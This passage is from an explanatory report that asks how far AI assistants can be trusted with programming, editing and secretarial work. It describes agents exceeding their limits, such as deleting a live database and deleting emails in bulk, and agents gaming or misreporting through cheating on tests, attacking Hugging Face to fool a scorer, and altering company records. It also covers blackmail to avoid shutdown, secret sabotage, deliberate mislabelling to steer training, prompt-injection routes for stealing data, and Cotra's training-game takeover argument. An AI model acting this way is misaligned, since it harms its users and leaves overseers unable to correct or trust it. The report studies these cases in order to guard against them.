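On METR's software tasks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% chance of completing work that takes a human expert about 12 hours. If that carried over to other work, it should have completed about half of the projects near the index's median length of 11.5 hours, but in an earlier round of testing it completed 4.2% of all projects.

The Center for AI Safety also found that models don't do worse on the projects that take people longer, and if anything do slightly better. Current models can finish some coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music that a skilled person writes down quickly. A time horizon therefore describes a model's ability in one kind of work, and a client can't use a programming horizon to predict how well the same model will draw a floor plan.

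Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work by eye or ear. A programming agent can run a script and read the error message, but an agent designing a bathroom has to inspect its design visually. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it with a crude three-dimensional model that didn't match.

The Center for AI Safety had similar trouble when it tried replacing human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could still help track progress. But a developer who trained a model on its verdicts would often reward work that a client would refuse.

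An assistant can be an excellent programmer and still be a poor freelancer in general. Skill at coding is therefore not enough to show that an assistant is general-purpose, at least for models up to mid-2026, though this is no reason to avoid using one to repair scripts.

### What the client would still have to do

Neither METR's tasks nor the Remote Labor Index tests whether an assistant can settle a specification. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success. For the index, Mazeika and colleagues told agents not to ask questions and left out work that depends on dealing with the client. Brand and Burnham criticize both the index and GDPval for allowing no back-and-forth, and add that the index's tasks are separate from any company's policies or strategy. They think even very high scores would show that people could delegate many separate tasks and would spend more of the working day planning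 and checking.

A contractor's price includes some of that planning. An experienced programmer asked to fix the double counting would probably ask where the duplicate rows came from before changing anything. An assistant can ask too, but the benchmarks don't measure how often it asks the right question.

The case for the assistant is stronger when the codebase is unfamiliar. An outside contractor also starts without knowing the code, and a model can read thousands of lines in the time a person takes to find the right file. The high SWE-bench scores are good evidence that models can navigate unfamiliar code, since a model must find a fault in a large project before it can repair it.

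Responsibility is harder to transfer to an assistant. If a contractor's mistake gives the board a false growth figure, the client can demand a free repair and perhaps compensation. An assistant can make the repair at once, but it has no money or reputation of its own to lose. An outsourcing firm could let assistants write the code and pay a few people to agree on the brief with the client, review the result and take responsibility for it. The client would still have a contractor, but the contractor would need fewer programmers.

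For a single script, a manager who can program may not need the firm. If the repair would take a stranger 45 minutes, it is within the 80% horizon of every model in the table above, and the manager can read the change before accepting it. A manager who can't program sees only that the total is now right, and it would also be right if the assistant had subtracted December at the end instead of repairing the script.

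## How much independence these jobs need and users give

A manager who can't read code still has to decide how closely to supervise an assistant that writes it. The same decision comes up with invitations and edited reports. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five possible arrangements, which they name after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How Thursday's meeting moves |
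|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager picks a new time and asks the assistant for a draft invitation |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the manager can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the work, but asks which colleagues matter most |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant chooses Friday and needs only a yes before it sends the invitation |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant moves the meeting, and the manager can only read the log or switch it off |

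Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities, so a very capable agent might still have to consult its user before every step. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale covers similar ground, but rates the system instead of the person's role.)

Ability still limits which levels of autonomy are worth choosing. A developer can make a capable agent ask more often with little loss of quality, but a weak agent will do worse work if it asks less often. The test Feng and colleagues propose also mixes autonomy with ability. An evaluator starts by giving the agent no help, adds a little each round until the agent reaches a set success rate, and assigns a level based on how much help it needed. An assistant that never consulted anyone and was usually wrong would get a low autonomy level, even though it would work entirely on its own in an office.

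Editing suits the collaborator role, because the author can take over and rewrite any sentence. Programming allows the assistant more independence. The manager can be an observer while the assistant works on a disposable copy, and an approver when the repaired script is ready to replace the old one. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5, the observer level, may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but accept that a closed environment like the disposable copy can justify it.

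A secretary's tasks need different levels of independence. The assistant can sort the mail with the manager as an observer. It needs the manager as a consultant to learn that lunch with Anna matters more than Friday's review, and probably as an approver before it tells Anna's office anything. A single permission setting for the whole assistant will be too strict for some tasks or too loose for others.

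### What users allow

Company records are the best evidence of how much independence users give AI assistants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers built on its models.

In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, and people who stay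 for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that growing trust was part of the cause. By mid-February they had become somewhat shorter. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

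Of the sampled tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged both from the context of each call. The researchers found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. They also couldn't see how customers' systems combined the calls, or whether a person reviewed the results later. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

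Irreversible calls can be a small share of all calls and still occur in many jobs. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 27% of 40-call jobs would include at least one. In practice, these calls are probably concentrated in secretarial work.

The same study rated groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, and monitoring email for urgent messages scored almost the same. Restaurant reservations scored only 3 to 4 for autonomy. The clerical tasks that agents did most independently therefore committed people to very little.

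Later data suggest that people make most of the decisions about what to do and leave most of the method to the assistant. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to build it. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, so knowing the subject seems to help people delegate more.

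People also delegate larger jobs than they used to. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May, 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, the company's programming agent, had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated the hours, and one such request is weak evidence of a user's habits. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic employees' agents were working six hours for every hour of human work.

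### Why people click yes

When an assistant asks for approval at every step, its user gets into the habit of agreeing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can do little harm. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer refused seven of them. If all its decisions were right, a person would have had to read 713 harmless requests to catch the seven bad ones.

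Users often respond by loosening the settings. A sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

It also reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

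The testers had no work of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a manager whose company card is at stake. Anthropic was also about to make the automatic check the default. But even people three times as watchful would have missed more than half of the commands. The testers caught only six commands that the automatic check missed, so requiring both to agree would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

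People pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. An assistant should therefore probably ask a manager once to approve its plan for rearranging the week, rather than ask about each calendar search.

But people can read a plan carefully and still defer to whoever wrote it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) asked 50 professional analysts to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each main decision, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. On four decisions about the analysis, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

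Deferring may have done little harm here because both options were reasonable, but it still weakens the consultant's role as an independent check. If an assistant asks whether to move a meeting to Thursday or Friday and gives a good reason for Friday, the manager will usually say Friday, and may remember it as their own idea.

### Limits that need less attention

A harness can ask for confirmation only before consequential acts, such as sending, paying or deleting. This removes most of the questions, but someone has to decide which acts are consequential. If every email counts, the manager has to approve "Thanks, see you then" along with the message about Anna's contract. If a model decides case by case, it will make some mistakes.

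Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In tests it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A similar error in office work would be cancelling a board meeting after being asked to tidy up a manager's calendar.

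Spending caps don't require anyone to judge consent. If the bank enforces a weekly limit of £200 on the assistant's card, the assistant can't lose more than £200 a week through card payments, however badly it chooses. The limit has to apply to total spending, because a limit on each payment would still allow many small ones. But the cap will also block a sensible £250 deposit when the manager is on a plane and can't approve an exception, and it won't prevent a tactless email. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) recommends similar budgets for time, computation and the number of attempts.

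An assistant with a restricted account might have its own email address and see only when the manager is busy. Because it can't read the manager's email, it can't reveal a worry about the contract, but it also can't find the old message in which Anna mentioned being vegetarian. This protection removes much of what makes a secretary useful.

Sandboxes suit programming best, because the assistant can work on a copy of the script. But each new ability has to be set up, and Anthropic points out that anything requiring the network breaks the isolation. An assistant working as a secretary in a sealed sandbox could write an invitation but not send it.

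Letting users undo an agent's actions takes less of their time than asking them to check each one beforehand. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because the user can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Tracked changes do the same for an editor. For a secretary, a harness could hold each email for ten minutes so that the manager could withdraw it. The delay would rarely matter, except for urgent requests such as booking a restaurant's last table. However, software can't undo an email once the recipient has read it.

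These limits work best when software outside the model enforces them. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. If the bank enforces a £200 spending limit, the limit holds even when the model misinterprets its instructions or decides to spend more.

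Osmani suggests that the maximum autonomy for a task should depend on its risk, how easily it can be reversed, and how well people can verify the result. A major change to payment software that has strong tests and is easy to reverse may warrant more independence than a documentation task with no reliable standard of correctness.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, of the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give up control. They reviewed claims about AI agents and considered how each level of autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. A language model's error may produce one bad answer in a chat, but in an agent it can spread through its later steps. An outsider who hijacks an agent can steal confidential information, then use it to damage the user's reputation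 and find more victims. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

The paper's table of levels counts any agent that creates and runs new code as "fully autonomous", which would include an ordinary programming assistant. But its main argument concerns systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An assistant confined to a disposable copy has such constraints, so the argument doesn't rule out a good deal of unsupervised programming.

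The most persuasive reply is that human involvement is not the same as human control. In its February study, Anthropic argued that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people need to be able to monitor an agent and intervene. The later experiment supports this, because only about one in seven testers vetoed the dangerous command when they had the chance. A spending limit or a sandbox can give a manager more control with less involvement.

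Mitchell and colleagues' rule that risk rises with autonomy is also too simple if it ignores the agent's access.

However, monitoring takes attention too. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Automatic reviewers can do some of the monitoring, but Trębacz and colleagues found that people and other AI systems could mislead theirs, and they warn that it doesn't guarantee security. Mitchell and colleagues therefore have good reason to oppose agents with no outside limits at all, which none of the three jobs needs.

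### Whether a secretary who always asks is worth having

Suppose a manager handles 30 messages and calendar changes a day at three minutes each, or 90 minutes. If an assistant prepares them and the manager approves each one in 20 seconds, the manager spends ten minutes and saves 80. If the manager has to spend two minutes looking up the background to each item, and then redo one in five, the work takes 78 minutes and the manager saves only 12. An assistant that needs approval for everything it sends is therefore well worth having if the manager can recognise a good draft quickly.

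An assistant that asks about every internal step is much less worthwhile. With eight steps per item, the manager would face 240 questions a day. Answering them at five seconds each would take only 20 minutes, but most would come after the point where Anthropic's testers had almost stopped noticing dangerous commands.

Approval also causes delays. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that Anthropic's account leaves out whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Keeping a secretary agent busy usually doesn't matter, and the manager can approve its messages in batches. Delay does matter when someone else is waiting, for instance if the restaurant will hold Anna's table only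 until 11.

A human secretary, instead of the manager, could review and approve an agent's messages, referring only the difficult ones to the manager. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the research by Wilmers and colleagues, describes an administrative assistant at Anthropic who built an agent for scheduling and sorting email. The assistant's team was moving towards coordination and planning.

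Approval can also depend on whom the work affects. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses automatic approval for all of his own coding but checks each review himself when Claude Code reviews a colleague's code for him. A manager could similarly let the assistant block out time for private work but personally approve every invitation.

Even if a manager's approvals never change anything, that is weaker evidence for dropping them than it looks, because the manager may be missing mistakes. When a manager approves 60 invitations in a row, the true rate of bad invitations is probably below 5% if the manager notices every mistake, but it could be about 37% if they notice only 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did. To find out which case applies, the manager could have someone plant a few wrong invitations, with the harness set never to send them, and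 count how many they approve.

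## Whether the danger lies in access or in the assistant's own aims

Suppose the manager's assistant sends Anna's draft contract to a rival company. It may have obeyed an instruction the rival hid in an email, picked the wrong address from the contacts, or been working towards something the manager never asked for. The manager loses the contract in each case, but the remedies differ. People who think the danger lies in access would limit what the assistant can read and send, while those who think it lies in the assistant's aims would care more about its training, because a system with the wrong aims can misuse almost any access.

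An assistant has an aim of its own, as the term is used here, if it steers towards a result in varied situations even though its principal didn't ask for that result and wouldn't want it. Such an aim needn't involve feelings or a wish to survive.

### How a stranger's email becomes an instruction

The assistant receives the manager's request and everything else it reads as one long text, and it has no reliable way to tell which sentences came from the manager. Simon Willison named attacks that exploit this "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a stranger who emails somebody's assistant, claims to be passing on the user's wishes, and asks it to forward password-reset messages and then delete them. Anyone who receives those messages can take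 over the user's accounts.

Willison argues that stealing data becomes easy when an assistant has private data, content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. A secretary needs all three, because the manager's mailbox is private, anyone who knows the address can write to it, and the assistant has to send replies. Taking away any of these removes a large part of the job. The one-file editor has private data and may read text that an outsider wrote, but it can't send anything. A programming assistant working on a disposable copy is equally safe from data theft as long as it has no network connection.

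Many programming assistants do have a route by which private data can get out. In 2025 researchers reported a flaw in the official software that connects AI assistants to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An outsider could post a problem report in a public project, and an assistant that read it could expose material from the owner's private projects. Willison lists more than a dozen other products with similar flaws, and says that their makers fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left. But users can open a new route by combining tools from different suppliers. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a later case in which a security company showed that hidden text on a web page could make Google's Antigravity coding tool collect a user's passwords and send them out.

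Most of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, so they are better evidence that such theft is possible than of how often it happens. None of them requires the assistant to have aims of its own. A model is useful to the manager because it follows written instructions, and a stranger can exploit the same ability.

### How often attacks succeed

In spring 2025 the security start-up Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) held a month-long contest to make AI agents misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) counted about 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4%. The contestants competed for $171,800 in prizes, so they were probably more persistent than most people who would attack a manager's mailbox.

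More recent models resist some attacks well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, puts the chance that a single attempt will get a model to help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. However, these attempts are jailbreaks, in which the user attacks the model, rather than prompt injections, in which a stranger uses the model against the user. Willison considers them separate problems, and a model that resists one may not resist the other as well.

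A low success rate offers limited protection when an attacker can easily try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. At 5.7%, 12 attempts would give the same chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that rejects one message will probably reject similar ones, but an attacker can vary the wording. For this reason Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

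### Two assistants that deleted too much

An assistant can also do serious damage without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing a programming agent made by Replit. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any changes.

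When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at empty query results and run commands without permission. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he then restored it himself. Replit responded with three changes that limit the damage whatever the cause: it separated test databases from live ones automatically, improved its recovery system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

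In the second case, in February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the assistant OpenClaw to her inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting messages in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

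Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a conference speaker who said Yue had lost her entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. "Hundreds" is probably the safest figure, since Windows Central worked from Yue's own posts and the speaker was retelling the story.

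Yue blamed compaction. When a session's text grows too long for the model, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, and she believes the summary left out her instruction to wait. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox that was too small to trigger compaction. She had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but wasn't sure she had found them all. Under either explanation, the agent was trying to tidy the inbox, which was the job she had given it.

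Security against outsiders would have prevented neither deletion. A permission that the harness enforced outside the model could have prevented both.

### Cotra's argument

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, describes how a model could acquire harmful aims through ordinary commercial training. Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks, such as software development, writing novels and forecasting. Magma rewards Alex according to human judgements and other measures of performance.

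1. The training makes Alex a capable planner that can pursue long-term goals in unfamiliar situations.
2. Alex comes to understand its own position: that it is a model in training, how the training works, and what its evaluators tend to believe.
3. The evaluators make predictable mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Training therefore favours a model that behaves well whenever it might be caught and deceives when that pays. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
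4. After release, many copies of Alex do work that people no longer understand well enough to supervise. Taking control then becomes the best way to secure future rewards, or to pursue whatever other goals Alex has picked up.

The third step can happen in an office. Suppose an evaluator compares two revisions of the manager's report. One reads smoothly, while in the other the assistant has noted in the margin that the new growth figure undermines the plan to open more offices. An evaluator who hasn't noticed the problem may prefer the smooth version, and training then rewards the assistant for leaving out bad news. Penalising detected deception doesn't necessarily help, because the assistant may learn to hide it better instead of becoming more honest.

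Cotra makes three assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She considers the second plausible, and adopts the other two as a starting point for discussion, not as predictions. She also thought that real development would probably be slower, with more specialised models than in her story. (She names Drexler's services as the kind of arrangement she isn't describing.)

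Lemkin's lost database is not evidence for Cotra's argument. She lists deleting an entire codebase among the everyday problems a company would have to solve before it could sell a model, and she expects ordinary training to solve them. She worries that a company could fix every such fault and still produce Alex.

Much of the argument has held up. Companies use rewards to train general models on many kinds of work, and earlier sections described models that exploited the scoring. The most doubtful step is the claim that many small opportunities to deceive would give a model a single aim that connects them. Training could instead leave it with a collection of unrelated bad habits, such as claiming that a test passed when it didn't. These habits would do harm in an office, but they wouldn't be a plan to take control of anything.

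### The blackmail experiment

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would act against the company they worked for. In the best-known scenario, a model manages email at a fictional company with instructions to serve American interests. The emails show that the company has changed its strategy and is about to shut the model down, and that Kyle, the employee responsible, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object to it, or threaten to reveal the affair.

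Models from several companies chose blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. In a sample of reasoning from this scenario, a model acknowledges that its plan could count as blackmail, then argues that being shut down would stop it from serving its goal. The model therefore hadn't simply failed to notice that the act was wrong.

The scenario can be criticized as contrived, because the researchers supplied a strong goal, a threat to it, a damaging secret and a person to use it against, all in one mailbox. The 96% rate therefore doesn't show how often an assistant would blackmail anyone in a real office. But the researchers wanted to find out whether a model would do this at all, and real mailboxes do contain secrets and news of replacements.

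Anthropic's later research supports part of the objection. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. When a model with tools met an ethical dilemma, it seems to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction might. In a related test, where the model could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude. That suggests the model was slipping into a role more than pursuing a fixed aim, though the difference wouldn't matter much to the person receiving the threat.

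The researchers then tried several kinds of training on Sonnet 4. Before this training, the model misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

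In the most efficient training data, which looked quite different from the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. In separate experiments, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

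Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But a perfect score may overstate the improvement, because Anthropic has published the scenario and newer models may have learned about it from training data. Kutasov and colleagues used older models to avoid this problem. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

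### Newer models in simulated jobs

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in more recent models. They wrote simulated jobs, searched for the versions that produced the worst behaviour, and ran each of the resulting office scenarios 20 times per model. The failure rates therefore describe scenarios chosen because they produce bad behaviour. A model that never failed in 20 runs of a scenario could still have a true failure rate of up to about 15%.

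In one scenario, an assistant does the work of both a secretary and an editor. Marcus, who is closing his start-up, asks it to email the investors and tidy the company's records, which include an unexplained $35,000 payment to himself. In 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 altered records in ways that could hide evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. An assistant can do this without any aims of its own, because it is serving Marcus's. But in another run GPT-5.5 passed private information to the lawyer, and later warned the investors not to rely on the notice it had sent, although Marcus had told it to stop. In that run it was pursuing a goal that Marcus hadn't given it, and arguably a good one. If it had misread an innocent payment, Marcus would have suffered for its mistake.

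In a programming scenario, an AI agent has objected on ethical grounds to an experiment on another model, and a research team tells it to run the experiment anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in eight. The other 11 models together interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs, though many of them interfered openly. Twelve of the Gemini runs included a remark by the model that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. This difference is too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

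The best evidence that the danger lies in the assistant's own aims comes from a much simpler task. Lynch and colleagues showed a model a record of another AI refusing an instruction, and asked whether that AI had followed its instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant". They also told the model that developers would use records with this label to discourage such refusals in future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the researchers said that developers would instead use records labelled "compliant" for this purpose, its error rate fell to 3.3%.

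The records and the correct answer were identical in both conditions, so confusion about the facts can't explain the difference. The model's answer depended on the consequences of giving it. A clearer definition of "non-compliant" greatly reduced the problem. For another Claude model, Mythos Preview, wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, largely because the model often declined to give a label. The researchers had chosen refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the lower rates for other companies' models don't show that those models are more trustworthy.

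The labelling model had hardly any access. It couldn't send email, spend money or edit files, yet it could influence the training of other models with a single word. An editing assistant that produces only text has many more opportunities of this kind.

Lynch and colleagues cite a case from outside the laboratory involving MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw. When a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the code. Getting the code accepted may well have been its assigned task, so the agent could have been using a harmful method to pursue somebody else's goal.

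### Agents that cheat

An agent that cheats on a task does something its principal wouldn't want, but usually to finish what the principal asked for. Cheating is therefore somewhere between a mistake and the pursuit of the agent's own aims. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one, a user asks an agent to free up space in shared storage, and the agent deletes a large file that another team is still using.

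The company's figures and those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give these rates:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But a low score on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that an earlier version of Astra attacked targets outside the limits of simulated security tests more often than OpenAI's previous models had. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such actions to see what the model would attempt. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour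 in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

Cheating supports Cotra's argument if models that learn it go on to do worse things. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Such a result makes it harder to treat cheating as a narrow bad habit.

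### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents acting against their developer's wishes happened in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test in which tens of thousands of agents had to break into practice programs by a specified method. According to the test's designers, that method couldn't work for about 30–40% of the programs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate began exchanging messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

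Most agents joined the attack to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. But Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the activity, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, and warn that those agents made errors.

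Access clearly contributed to the attack. The agents could reach shared systems and the internet, where they found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed. Better isolation would have prevented the attack, but it wouldn't have removed the agents' interest in tricking the scorer.

People disagree about what the agents were trying to do. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compares the attack with the cheating known six months earlier, when single agents altered tests or looked up answers. She thinks the attack was more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. A reader replied that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their task.

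The reader's explanation fits the interest in the scorer, but it doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. That behavior may still have a simpler explanation than a shared goal. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, so they may have treated messages from their peers as legitimate instructions. In that case, part of the attack would resemble prompt injection, with the instructions coming from other agents instead of a stranger.

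### Which protection would have helped

| Case | Did the assistant need an aim of its own? | Would perfect security against outsiders have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub data leak | No | Yes |
| Replit's deleted database | No | No |
| Yue's deleted emails | No | No |
| Marcus's altered records | No, it served Marcus's aim | No |
| Blackmail in the 2025 test | Perhaps, or it was playing a role | No |
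| Wrong labels | Very probably | No |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Perhaps, beyond passing the test | No |

Perfect security against outsiders would have prevented only the data leak. Tighter limits on access would have helped in most of the other cases, since an agent can't delete a database it has no access to. They would not have helped with the labelling task, because the model misused the one ability the task required.

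For a manager choosing an assistant in December 2026, access is the more pressing concern. An assistant with access to important systems can already cause large losses through mistakes or injected instructions, while the clearest evidence that assistants have aims of their own comes from tests designed to reveal them. That could change as assistants take on longer and less closely supervised work, the situation Cotra describes.

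Wider access can make harmful payments both larger and more frequent. Suppose an assistant makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 payments, and a card limit caps each loss at £500. The expected loss is at most 50p per payment. Raising the limit to £5,000 raises that maximum to £5, if mistakes stay equally common. But attackers will try harder when there is more to steal, and an assistant with an aim of its own may find more occasions to pursue it. If harmful payments also became three times as common, the maximum expected loss would be £15 per payment, 30 times the original figure.

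This affects how much a good record tells us. A year without trouble under the £500 limit is decent evidence that mistakes won't cause trouble under the higher one. It is weaker evidence that attackers won't, because they may not have thought the assistant worth attacking at the lower limit. If Cotra is right, it is weaker still as evidence about the assistant's aims, because a model like Alex behaves well for as long as people can correct it.

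### Evidence that would separate the two

Researchers can replay an incident and change one thing at a time. They could run the same agent on a copy of Yue's inbox and restore her instruction after compaction. If the agent then waited for approval every time, the lost instruction would be enough to explain the deletions. If it kept deleting emails, they would have to look for another cause, such as a leftover instruction to be proactive.

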